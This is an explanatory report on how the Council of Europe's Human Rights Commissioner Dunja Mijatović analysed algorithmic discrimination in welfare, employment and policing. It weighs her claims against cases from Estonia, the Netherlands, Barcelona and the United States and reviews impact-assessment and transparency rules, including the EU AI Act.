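# Dunja Mijatović on algorithmic discrimination and automated decisions in public services

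## The Commissioner's role and her account of how algorithms discriminate

Dunja Mijatović, a specialist in media freedom from Bosnia and Herzegovina, was the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2024. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, with its own human rights treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and a court that enforces it. During her term, Mijatović repeatedly warned that the algorithms public authorities use to award benefits, direct police or screen job applicants can treat some groups worse than others without good reason. An algorithm here is any set of instructions that a computer follows to turn information about a person into a result, such as a risk score.

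### The office and its powers

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, elected Mijatović on 25 January 2018, according to the Council's biography, *MIJATOVIĆ Dunja*. She was the fourth Commissioner. From 2010 to 2017 she had been Representative on Freedom of the Media at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Commissioner's term lasts six years and cannot be renewed, and Agence Europe reported that hers would end on 31 March. In her farewell statement, which the Council of Europe (2024) published the day before, she said that work on artificial intelligence (AI) had to continue.

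The Commissioner can advise governments but cannot give them orders. The founding text, the Council of Europe's *Draft Resolution (99) 50* (1999), describes a "non-judicial institution" that may not take up individual complaints. The Commissioner may issue recommendations, opinions and reports and may contact governments directly, and states must help with the Commissioner's travel and provide information in good time. According to the Council of Europe, the Commissioner visits countries, often following up with a report or letter to the authorities, publishes thematic advice, speaks in public, and can intervene as a third party before the European Court of Human Rights. A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm therefore cannot bring the case to the Commissioner, but the Commissioner can draw wider conclusions from reliable accounts of such cases.

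Five texts contain most of what Mijatović said on the subject:

- July 2018: a comment, *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, one of her first public positions in office.
- 2018: a report on Estonia, which discusses automation in welfare.
- May 2019: *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights* (the 2019 Recommendation), addressed to all member states.
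- January 2021: a speech, *Human Rights in the Era of AI*, with a passage on "digital welfare".
- May 2023: *Human rights by design* (2023) (the 2023 Follow-up), which reviews how states had acted on the 2019 Recommendation.

Much of this concerns automated decision-making, which the 2019 Recommendation defines as making a decision by automated means, usually to aid or replace human judgement. The term includes systems that do not use AI, such as a fixed formula that adds up points and flags a file for inspection, as well as machine-learning systems, which learn their own rules from thousands of old files.

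### From human bias to an official's decision

Mijatović set out the core of her account briefly and without technical detail in her 2018 comment. "Machines function on the basis of what humans tell them," she wrote, and if humans feed a system their conscious or unconscious biases, the result will "inevitably" be biased. She was therefore concerned about the lack of diversity among the people who design such systems. The system reproduces the bias and may strengthen it, and because the result comes from a calculation, it also acquires what she called an "appearance of objectivity". Harm occurs when somebody acts on a flawed result without questioning it.

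For example, suppose a welfare office's inspectors have for years visited one immigrant district more often than the rest of the city, so the office's files contain more fraud cases from that district. Software trained on the files gives a high risk score to anyone with the district's postcode. A caseworker takes the score for a neutral finding and opens an investigation, and a year later the files contain even more cases from the district.

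The 2018 comment does not describe that last step, in which a system's output becomes its next input. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory body, later examined it in a case study of predictive policing. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *FRA Report on artificial intelligence and discrimination*, police who go to only one area because of biased crime records will mainly detect crime in that area, and the bias can grow over time.

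Mijatović's account had changed in two ways by her 2021 speech. She said that digital technologies increasingly calculated and paid social benefits "without the involvement of humans". That arrangement leaves no caseworker to question the score. She also pointed to errors that had affected large numbers of beneficiaries.

The 2023 Follow-up starts with the "existing inequalities, and power asymmetries" of the society in which an authority deploys the system. Machine learning picks up the prevailing patterns and assumptions in its data, so it entrenches and worsens existing biases. Harm can arise at any point in a system's life, including when developers collect the data and build the model. This explanation is stronger than the 2018 one because it does not require a prejudiced designer. A careful team working from accurate records of an unequal society can still build a system that discriminates.

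### Direct and indirect discrimination

The invented welfare office also shows the legal difference between direct and indirect discrimination. If the software raised a person's score because of their ethnic origin, that would be direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a legally protected characteristic. The postcode rule mentions no such characteristic, but if most people in the district belong to one ethnic minority, postcode works as a proxy for ethnicity. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination. Deleting ethnicity from the files would not prevent it, since the postcode carries much of the same information.

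Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that indirect discrimination can be lawful under EU law if the authority shows that its rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A skewed result therefore calls for justification but does not prove that the rule is unlawful. The welfare office would have to show that scoring by postcode helps to find fraud, and that no other effective method would burden the minority less.

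### The groups she named

In the 2018 comment, Mijatović wrote that there was increasing evidence that women, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and LGBTI persons suffer particularly from biased algorithms. The 2019 Recommendation also lists children, older people, economically disadvantaged persons, and "racial" and religious groups. Of these additions, poverty matters most for public services, because poor people depend on benefits and so go through these systems more often than anyone else. It is also the hardest to use in court, since it is not among the main protected characteristics that Holstege and colleagues list from European non-discrimination law.

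The list in the 2023 Follow-up is short again, naming women, young people, persons with disabilities and persons with a minority background. It omits LGBTI people, older people and the poor. These omissions may not mean much, because the Follow-up offers the list only "for instance" and elsewhere calls for attention to children and marginalised communities. A more substantial change is the emphasis on "intersectional" harm, meaning disadvantage that comes from a combination of characteristics, such as being both older and a woman.

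In March 2023 Mijatović met 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures (ombudsman institutions, equality bodies and national human rights institutions). One participant warned that reducing a system's risk of gender discrimination may increase its risk of discrimination based on disability or ethnicity.

### How well the evidence supports her account

The best-supported claim in Mijatović's 2018 comment was that bias can pass from data into results. She cited FRA's *#BigData* (2018), a focus paper published five weeks earlier, which explains how data-based decisions can discriminate and suggests solutions. Because the paper is not an audit of a working welfare or police system, it is better evidence that bias can pass into results than that it inevitably does.

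She also cited studies showing that Google was more likely to display adverts for highly paid jobs to men than to women. Galdón-Clavell (2026) notes in *Applied and Filtered* that Datta and colleagues reported a result of this kind in 2015. This is evidence of an unequal outcome, but it comes from a commercial platform and involves no public official or legal entitlement.

Her example from public services was software that had wrongfully excluded people from healthcare and disability benefits. The comment does not name the system or the country. The example shows that a flawed system can seriously harm people who depend on it, but establishing discrimination would require knowing whether the errors fell more heavily on one group than on another. The comment also cites no study for the idea that people trust a result more because a computer produced it. Mijatović did say in a speech in February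 2019 that non-governmental organisations had alerted her to difficulties with automated decisions in social benefits.

Research from 2025 and 2026 more firmly supports the early steps. Holstege and colleagues studied the risk profile that the Dutch Executive Agency for Education used from 2012 to 2023 to check whether students were wrongly receiving grants. This simple rule-based system gave higher scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger, or lived near their parents. Together, these three criteria disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. The profile scored more than 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years.

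This supports Mijatović's broad definition of automated decision-making, since a warning about machine learning alone would not have covered this case. It also fits her point about the appearance of objectivity, although the study did not test whether officials trusted the score because it seemed objective. Holstege and colleagues attribute poor oversight of such systems to limited enforcement capacity and a lack of awareness.

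Checking for bias beforehand may not be enough either. Amsterdam found bias while testing a model meant to detect welfare fraud, revised the model, and then found in a live pilot that some bias remained, including against women. The city abandoned the model, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw.

The Barcelona audit by Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing organisation Eticas, fits her account less well. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, searches for candidates on a commercial platform, and its own analysts then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results therefore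 looked fair overall, but not within particular kinds of job.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-salary jobs (€15,000–24,000) | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

A ratio below 0.80 is a common American benchmark for adverse impact, but EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number. The gap between men and women was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, an example of the intersectional harm that Mijatović stressed in 2023.

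The audit could not establish where the disparities came from. The mix of candidates, the platform's filters and the analysts' discretion could each have contributed. The vendor did not disclose how its matching worked, the agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts chose, and the data lacked candidates' qualifications and experience. In Mijatović's account, a human bias passes into a machine and an official then accepts the result. In Barcelona, people made choices before, during and after the search, and nobody can say which of those choices, if any, introduced the bias. Galdón-Clavell also notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use, so it is hard to know whether Barcelona is typical.

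The weakest step in Mijatović's account is the official who does not question the result, which does happen but is not the rule. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) surveys earlier research in which some people defer too much to algorithms and others discount a good algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. One finding in that survey supports her account, since Sele and Chugunova observed that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where a check matters most.

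The clearest counterexample comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's likelihood of entering foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children whose cases came with a score, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The workers decided in groups, had information that the algorithm lacked, and were free to ignore the score. A benefits system that pays or refuses claims without human involvement has none of these protections, so the trial is not evidence that such a system would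 be safe.

Results like these are close to what Mijatović hoped the technology would achieve. In 2018 she wrote that the benefits of basing decisions on mathematical calculation "can be enormous", and in 2021 she acknowledged that digital welfare systems had potential advantages. The 2023 Follow-up goes further, citing "untapped potential" to expose prejudice and stereotypes and help prioritise those most in need. It calls for states to fund research into how AI could promote equality.

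The American trial is encouraging on that point but not conclusive. When workers had the score, they investigated low-risk Black children less often, at rates similar to those for other low-risk children, and Grimon and Mills found no distinguishable increase in harm. Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups also halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant at conventional levels, and Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

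## What she said about automated welfare in Estonia and the Netherlands

Mijatović's first concrete case of automated welfare came from Estonia, which she visited from 11 to 15 June 2018, ten weeks into her term. The visit was mainly about gender equality, older people and national human rights structures. Estonia runs much of its administration online, and doctors enter patients' diagnoses and treatment in a national health information system. Her *Report of the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe* (2018), dated 28 September, discusses benefit algorithms in one paragraph of a section on older people and new technologies and in one sentence of the recommendations, but not in the opening summary.

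Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had told Mijatović about "recent difficulties" with social benefits. After a reform of support for people partly or wholly unable to work, "machines and algorithms were used to automatically re-evaluate incapacity levels". She said that the e-health platform held incomplete data, that there was a lack of in-person interviews, and that some people with disabilities, including older people, had reportedly lost benefits. She did not name the NGOs, describe the software or give the number of people affected.

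She was firmer in her recommendation, urging the authorities to investigate "errors related to the use of algorithms in decisions about social benefits" and prevent them from happening again. That wording implies the errors had occurred, although she offered no evidence beyond what the NGOs had told her.

She also raised older people's limited internet use as a problem for online services. In 2016, 47% of Estonians aged about 65 to 75 used the internet once a week, compared with 85% of the general population, and there were no figures for people over 74. She asked the authorities to collect those figures and to study what keeps older people offline.

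### How a missing record could cost someone a benefit

Since the reform, Estonia has assessed how much ability to work people with long-term health problems still have, instead of how much they have lost, with the aim of helping more of them into jobs. The Unemployment Insurance Fund, a public body, began these assessments on 1 July 2016. At the start of 2016, 97,459 people were receiving incapacity pensions, according to *State's activity upon preparing for the work ability reform* (National Audit Office of Estonia, 2017).

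Within months, the auditors found that the health information system lacked some of the data the assessors needed and that the rest was of poor quality. In almost half of all cases, the Fund had to ask healthcare providers for more information. These findings are the best independent support for what the NGOs told Mijatović, since they come from a state body and predate her visit by 16 months. But they also show that the Fund often noticed the gaps and tried to fill them, so an incomplete record did not automatically lead to a lost benefit.

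The Ministry of Social Affairs' *Methodology for Assessment of Work Ability* (2020), revised almost two years after her visit, sets out the process. Applicants describe how well they manage in seven areas, such as moving, manual activity and communication. An expert doctor compares the answers with the health records and rates each limitation from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete limitation). The Fund then uses the doctor's opinion to decide how much work ability the person has.

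Suppose a man has severe back pain, but his family doctor never entered the diagnosis in the system. The methodology requires health data to support an applicant's statements, so the expert doctor cannot rely on his word alone. The Fund writes to the family doctor and extends the case by up to ten working days. If no data arrive, it asks the expert either to state that no evaluation is possible or to judge from the available records, which show no back problem.

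An in-person examination might reveal the mistake, but under the rules the expert sees the applicant only if the records contradict each other or differ significantly from the application. If the man has never consulted a doctor about his back, the expert does not see him. So the two faults Mijatović describes, incomplete data and no interview, can easily occur together.

A mistake can also spread from one benefit to another. The Social Insurance Board, which determines how severe a person's disability is, can draw on the expert opinion from the work ability assessment. Estonia's Supreme Court, the Riigikohus (2019), heard one such case, in which the Fund had relied on an expert's opinion to refuse an allowance. When the claimant objected, the same doctor reviewed the health data again and reached the same conclusion. The Board then relied on that opinion too. The court held that the authorities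 must explain such decisions in a way the applicant can understand.

This failure comes from missing data and can occur without a biased programmer or prejudiced training data, so it is a different kind of harm from the one at the centre of Mijatović's 2018 comment. The lost benefits also do not establish discrimination, because everyone who goes through the assessment has a health problem, and Mijatović did not report whether the gaps in the data harmed some applicants, such as people with mental illness, more than others.

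### Whether an algorithm made the decisions

The methodology gives the assessment to a doctor, which is hard to square with "machines and algorithms". The law raises a similar doubt. Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann (2023), in *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration*, date the Fund's power to issue decisions without direct human involvement to 15 March 2019, nine months after Mijatović's visit. (Zolkin worked at the Fund.)

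The NGOs could still be right, because the process may have differed in 2018 and a public body can use software before a law expressly allows it. Mijatović's later definition of automated decision-making would also cover a program that only prepares a doctor's decision. But the evidence does not show that a computer cancelled anybody's benefits on its own.

A doctor's involvement may also protect applicants less than it seems. The Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News reported in *Doctor submits thousands of work ability assessments within just 10 months* that one doctor submitted 3,522 assessments in that time. That is about 17 per working day, although a form typically takes an hour and a half. The work was mainly analysing information on a computer. A doctor working that fast has little time to ask why a diagnosis is missing, although the Fund's director, Meelis Paavel, said that this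 doctor's decisions were not among the worst in quality.

### The government's reply and what happened later

The Government of Estonia (2018) sent its comments on 25 September, three days before the date on the report. Officials corrected figures on poverty among older people, disputed a remark about Soviet-era care homes and defended a tender for services to women who had suffered violence. They did not mention the benefit decisions or promise an investigation. Their silence is weak evidence either way, although officials who corrected such small points might be expected to object if the report described an algorithm that did not exist.

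Others paid little attention to the episode. In *Commissioner's recommendations deserve consideration*, the Estonian Human Rights Centre, an NGO, discussed Mijatović's remarks on AI in care for older people but not the benefit errors. She described the errors again in her speech *We need to act now and put human rights at the centre*, given in Helsinki on 26 February 2019. She still used the word "reportedly" and did not say what the outcome was.

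Estonia's equality body, the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner, was in a poor position to investigate. The Estonian commissioner told Mijatović during the visit that losing a temporary grant had cut the office's resources by about 60%. The office could no longer research topics on its own initiative without outside funding, and it expected AI to bring new types of discrimination that would require special skills.

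Six years later, Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office and its partners examined the state's virtual assistant, automated border gates and a decision-support tool called OTT in *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024). They did not audit the work ability assessment.

Missing data remained a problem long after the visit. Sirlis Sõmer-Kull, a board member of the Fund, said 4–5% of applications end in an appeal, according to ERR News' *Thousands fewer people designated unable to work in Estonia in recent years*. She said the main reason the Fund revises decisions is missing information, which doctors had sometimes not entered in the system. In May 2026 the Chancellor of Justice, Estonia's ombudsman, told a dissatisfied applicant that anyone the Fund had assessed wrongly because of incomplete data could apply again,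 according to Õiguskantsler's *Töövõime hindamine* (2026).

Incomplete files can also hurt people by delaying decisions. ERR News' *Work ability reform* reported that 113 applicants had waited more than 45 working days for a decision, in some cases because an application needed more information. People had to get by without income while they waited.

Nobody has shown how many people wrongly lost benefits. The Estonian Chamber of People with Disabilities (2026) has criticised assessment practice since 2018, especially repeat assessments, which it says often lack adequate reasons. This matches the date and subject of the complaint in Mijatović's report. The Chamber notes that the number of people with an officially recognised disability fell from an estimated 145,000 in 2015 to 104,000 in June 2025, and concludes that many who need support no longer get it. The Fund reports a smaller drop in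 the number of people receiving work ability benefits, from 103,000 in 2021 to 99,000, and Sõmer-Kull pointed to medication and people's ability to adapt. Neither set of figures separates people who recovered from those whom assessors wrongly turned down.

### The 2021 warning against "digital welfare"

Mijatović spoke online on 20 January 2021 at an event organised by two German ministries. She placed her speech in the context of the pandemic, which had hit already disadvantaged people hardest, and criticised states for "rushing into more 'digital welfare'" on the "sometimes erroneous assumption" that technology would be faster, better and cheaper.

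The Estonian reform gives some support to her doubts about speed and cost. The National Audit Office of Estonia found that the state failed to finish a new information system for benefits by the end of 2016 and had to develop a temporary one, which cost an extra €1.2 million and did not solve all the problems. The temporary system could not request pension data in bulk, so the Fund also risked paying people money they were not entitled to.

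Mijatović wanted governments to answer four questions before they introduced a system:

- What safeguards does it need?
- What contingencies must it cover?
- What laws are required for oversight?
- What happens if something goes wrong?

The Estonian case shows why the practical question about contingencies matters. Whoever designs a benefits system has to decide in advance how it will treat a blank record. The blank can count against the applicant, stop the case or trigger an interview, and each choice puts the burden of the missing information on somebody different.

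She also asked authorities to tell people promptly and clearly when a service uses AI, and to let them deal with a professional instead if they ask. Her reason was that people often cannot opt out of a public service. This applies especially to welfare, because a benefit claimant, unlike a company's customer, cannot go elsewhere.

She argued less carefully when she said that past errors were "proof that we cannot rely on the decisions made by algorithms". She named none of the cases, and errors in some systems do not show that every system is unreliable. Those errors do support her more modest demand that authorities understand a system's flaws and its possible effects on human rights before using it.

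Mijatović did not mention the Netherlands in the speech, although the Dutch government had resigned five days earlier over a scandal about childcare benefits. She did not mention the scandal either. Her remark about errors that affected "large numbers of beneficiaries" could refer to several countries, so the speech is not evidence of what she thought about the Dutch case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

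In the Netherlands, the Tax Administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. Four things combined to cause the harm:

- **Risk profiling.** Parents received the benefit in advance, and the Tax Administration checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores.
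- **Nationality.** The model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch national. Officials also used nationality in other fraud checks.
- **Strict recovery.** Under the prevailing reading of the law, a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the parent's own contribution, could cost a family the benefit for the entire year. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.
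- **Officials' decisions.** Staff stopped payments, sent the demands and refused payment plans to parents whom they considered seriously at fault.

For instance, a mother without Dutch citizenship might have paid slightly too little towards her childcare. Her nationality made her more likely to be checked, the check uncovered the shortfall, and the recovery rule turned a debt of perhaps a few hundred euros into one of many thousands. The same rule applied to Dutch citizens who made the same mistake, but they were less likely to be checked.

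Mijatović named the scandal in a single sentence of the 2023 Follow-up's chapter on remedies. She wrote that the Tax Administration received a €2.75 million fine in 2021 "for its use of a discriminatory algorithm during the Dutch childcare benefits scandal". She did not explain there how the algorithm worked or what happened to the parents.

She mentioned the fine alongside a larger one of €3.7 million. The Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed the larger fine, its highest until then, in 2022 because the Tax Administration had unlawfully processed personal data for six years in a "fraud identification facility". The Follow-up describes this facility as "algorithm-based", but it was essentially a blacklist on which staff recorded people they suspected of fraud. A blacklist can do great damage without any calculation, because officials may treat anyone on it as a cheat. The larger fine is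 therefore weaker evidence about algorithms than the smaller one.

### SyRI and a probable mix-up

The same chapter of the Follow-up describes harm in the Netherlands more vividly, but attributes it to a different system. This was SyRI (System Risk Indication), although the Follow-up does not use the name. SyRI was a risk model for detecting welfare and other fraud. It linked data from different public bodies and flagged people whom an authority might want to investigate. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague overturned the law behind it.

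According to the Follow-up, the court found that the law violated the right to privacy and also referred to its discriminatory effects. The summary also describes how the system profiled groups of beneficiaries as high-risk. The authorities then wrongly told them to repay large sums, which ruined families financially and left many people depressed.

That description fits the childcare scandal much better than SyRI. SyRI produced reports on people who might deserve investigation, but did not itself calculate debts or demand repayment. Ruinous repayment demands were the defining feature of the childcare scandal, yet the Follow-up does not mention them when it discusses that scandal a page later. The summary most likely conflated the two cases.

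The Follow-up is a sound source for the outcome of the SyRI case, but not for the claim that SyRI drove people into debt. The case concerned whether a law gave people enough protection from intrusive data-matching, and a court could strike the law down without proof that it had ruined anyone. Families were ruined in the childcare scandal, by a rule that the courts upheld for years.

### How much of the Dutch harm came from algorithms

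One can object that Mijatović's emphasis on algorithms misplaces the blame. The model only selected files. People decided to include nationality in it, officials pursued the parents, and the authorities and courts read the law in a way that made the debts so large. If the Tax Administration had picked files at random and changed nothing else, it would still have ruined families over small mistakes.

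This objection correctly explains the size of the harm, but not who suffered it. With random checks, foreign nationals would have faced ruin about as often as anyone else who made the same mistake. A model that scores them as riskier sends more of them to officials, and so exposes more of them to the harsh rule. Discriminatory selection and harsh recovery of the money were separate wrongs, and each made the other worse.

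Much of this is consistent with Mijatović's account. She never claimed that software acts alone. In 2018 she traced bias to the people who instruct the machine, and in 2023 to the inequalities of the society around it. The use of nationality is also a simpler case than the postcode example, because the model used the characteristic directly rather than through a proxy.

Her account is less useful on the recovery rule. An assessment of the risk model could have led the Tax Administration to remove nationality from it, which would have made the selection of parents for checks fairer. But a parent who made a small mistake would still have owed the whole year's benefit unless the law, or the way officials and judges applied it, had changed.

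## Impact assessments, transparency and audits, including for police systems

Mijatović's main safeguard against a discriminatory risk model was the human rights impact assessment, a structured check of how a system may affect people's rights. It heads the list of ten areas for action in the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), the press release that accompanied the 2019 Recommendation on 14 May. She wanted states to make the assessment a legal duty for public authorities, with these steps:

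1. The authority assesses the system itself. If the system is new, it does this before buying or developing it.
2. An independent oversight body or outside expert reviews the system.
3. The authority publishes the assessment, including the reviewer's findings.
4. The authority repeats the exercise at each new phase of the system's life, for example when a pilot becomes a national service.

Assessors have to look beyond the software, at how officials gather the information that goes in and how they interpret what comes out.

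If an assessment finds a real risk to human rights, the authority must explain how it will prevent or reduce that risk. If the system is already running, the authority must suspend it until those measures are in place. If the authority cannot meaningfully reduce the risk, it should not use the system. Amsterdam decided not to use its welfare fraud model for this reason.

The rule sets clear consequences, but authorities must judge what counts as a "real" risk. In the 2023 Follow-up, Mijatović pointed them to the established human rights tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. An authority has to ask whether the risk that remains after all precautions is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Two careful officials could answer that differently, which is one reason the outside review matters.

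She also told authorities not to buy from a company whose secrecy prevents them from carrying out or publishing the assessment. In 2023 she told them not to use such companies' systems either. Barcelona's employment agency, whose supplier did not disclose how its matching worked, would have had to get the information or find another platform.

The 2023 text is also firmer in other ways. Mijatović asked for mandatory assessments before and after a system goes into use, covering all human rights. She objected to authorities relying on general ethical principles, which are vaguer than human rights law and weaken legal accountability. A 2022 Swedish study supports her concern. It found that government agencies knew AI could discriminate but did not systematically consider this in their risk analyses, which focused instead on ethics and integrity.

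### What authorities should disclose

Under the 2019 Recommendation, the public should be able to find out when an authority uses AI in decisions that significantly affect people. The person affected should also be able to understand how the authority reached the decision and how it was verified, so a notice saying only "we use an algorithm" would not be enough.

In 2023 Mijatović added that authorities should explain why they introduced the system, the advantages of automation and its risks to human rights. They should also publish the expected number of false positives and false negatives. In a fraud check, a false positive is an innocent person the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudster it misses.

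An invented example shows why those numbers matter. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit, and 1% of the claimants in every group commit fraud. A system flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the innocent claimants. One minority group makes up 20,000 of the claimants.

| | Minority group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudsters | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
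| Fraudsters flagged | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Innocent people | 19,800 | 79,200 | 99,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,980 (10%) | 2,970 (3.75%) | 4,950 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.5% | 17.7% | 13.9% |

The authority could truthfully announce that its system catches four in five fraudsters and classifies about 95% of claimants correctly, even though roughly six in seven of the people it flags are innocent. This happens because innocent claimants vastly outnumber fraudsters. Publishing the expected false positives, as Mijatović asked, would reveal this.

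The total of 4,950 false flags would not reveal the discrimination, because it would be the same if every group had a 5% error rate. The minority group makes up 20% of claimants but receives 40% of the false flags, and an innocent member of it is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person outside it. Only an audit that counts errors separately for each group would expose the difference. Mijatović's disclosure rule does not require figures by group, although she did want impact assessments to cover effects on protected groups.

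Such an audit can be hard to carry out because the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law forbids processing data on ethnic origin unless a legal exception applies. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) is studying ways around this problem. According to its *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme juni 2026* (2026), it is looking at how to offer the whole government a "selectivity scan", a testing tool from the state's economic forecasting agency, and will report on progress in early 2027.

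The auditor also needs to know who was innocent. An authority that investigates only the people its system flags won't learn about the 200 fraudsters it missed, so it needs to check some unflagged people as well.

### The stricter rule for police

Mijatović held police to a higher standard. Under the 2019 Recommendation, an independent auditor must test predictive policing systems for discriminatory effects before police deploy them. These systems forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. If the audit finds any discriminatory effect, police may not use the system.

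Five days before publishing that rule, she had warned about ethnic profiling by police. The summary of her comment, *Ethnic profiling* (Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, 2019), defines it as police using grounds such as race, language, religion or nationality in checks or surveillance without objective and reasonable justification. She wrote that governments may give police too much discretion, which officers then use to target people for their skin colour or language. Software could in principle narrow that discretion, unless it is trained on records of biased stops.

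How strict her rule is depends on what counts as a discriminatory effect. If any difference between groups counts, the rule comes close to a ban, because crime records partly reflect where police have looked and few predictive systems would pass. If only an unjustified difference counts, police could still defend a skewed result as necessary, and the rule's only substantial addition to existing law would be the independent audit.

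The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, endorsed the Recommendation's general proposals for use in policing and criminal justice.

Mijatović found support for checking systems in advance in the 2020 *Bridges* case, which concerned South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition. She reports in the 2023 Follow-up that the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the legal basis insufficient because it left officers too much discretion, and that the police had not adequately assessed the technology's effects on data protection and equality. The case is good evidence that police must look for bias, but she does not report a finding that the software performed worse for any group.

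In the Netherlands, nobody acted on a warning about OxRec, a tool the probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Dutch justice inspectorate reported in February 2026 that the software contained errors, that staff used wrong or badly outdated figures, and that its developers had designed it for a different population. OxRec also used proxies that could disadvantage people with a migration background.

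*Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (the State Commission), a Dutch government advisory body, recounts these findings. The probation service received warnings about discrimination in 2020 but took no concrete measures in the following years. It stopped using OxRec only after the inspectorate concluded that discrimination law prohibited its use. At 44,000 uses a year, the tool produced more than 200,000 further risk estimates during the delay. Under Mijatović's general rule, the service should have suspended the tool as soon as an assessment confirmed a real risk.

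Police elsewhere have continued to use such systems. Walker (2025) reported for Euronews in May that the Council of Europe's anti-racism body had found continued racial profiling in street stops and border checks, and that experts thought facial recognition could make it worse. A month later, Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025) described police using data to predict crime and profile people despite an "apparent ban" in the EU's AI Act. The ban covers only predictions that a particular person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits, and does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will occur.

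According to the State Commission, the Dutch police's own scientific advisory council went further in June 2025, advising police to stop trying to predict criminal behaviour by individuals. The council said that the benefits were often unclear and that some groups, often vulnerable ones, leave more digital traces than others and so attract disproportionate attention.

### Did the Netherlands make assessments mandatory?

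Mijatović's most encouraging example of progress was the Netherlands. She wrote in the 2023 Follow-up that in 2022 it became the first member state to require human rights impact assessments before public institutions use algorithms to evaluate or make decisions about people. She added that publishing the results was compulsory.

This appears to be wrong. Her text links to a parliamentary motion, which asks the government to act but does not create a legal duty. Her "legal framework" is a guide to assessing the effects of algorithms on fundamental rights, developed at Utrecht University. Four years later, the State Commission listed that guide among several frameworks for responsible use and wrote that there were still no binding quality standards for profiling by public bodies. There was also no single law covering all government profiling. Dutch authorities do have to assess privacy risks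 under EU data protection law, but that duty is narrower than the one Mijatović described.

DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reported in May that the government has also kept a related check voluntary. The State Commission had developed a "discrimination test" that public organisations can use to examine their own work, and wanted it to become compulsory. The interior ministry is instead funding a project team for four years to help organisations carry out the test, and hopes that as many as possible will eventually do it themselves.

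### Registers with gaps

A public register is a simpler form of transparency, since authorities only have to list and describe the algorithms they use. Helsinki and Amsterdam launched theirs in September 2020. In January 2021 the Dutch House of Representatives called for a national register, so that everyone could monitor whether the government's algorithms discriminate. Mijatović welcomed these efforts and asked other states to follow.

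The Netherlands now has a register, but it falls well short of that aim. Registration is voluntary, and each organisation decides how to classify its own systems. On 26 March 2026 the register held 1,392 algorithms, with 38 (under 3%) marked as high-risk AI. Many municipalities had not registered any. According to the State Commission, many entries concern office tasks such as processing email or removing names from documents.

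"High-risk AI" is a legal category, and the register has a separate one for other algorithms that directly affect people, so the figure of 38 does not prove that authorities are hiding dangerous systems. Still, the Dutch Data Protection Authority believes that organisations fail to recognise high-risk systems and are unsure of the definition. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public spending, has pointed to another explanation, which is that authorities have an incentive to rate their own systems as low-risk because they then have fewer rules to follow. The Data Protection Authority wants registration to become compulsory.

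### The EU's delayed duty

The EU's AI Act will turn part of Mijatović's proposal into law. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that help decide who receives public benefits. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a supervisory authority.

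The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed it to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028.

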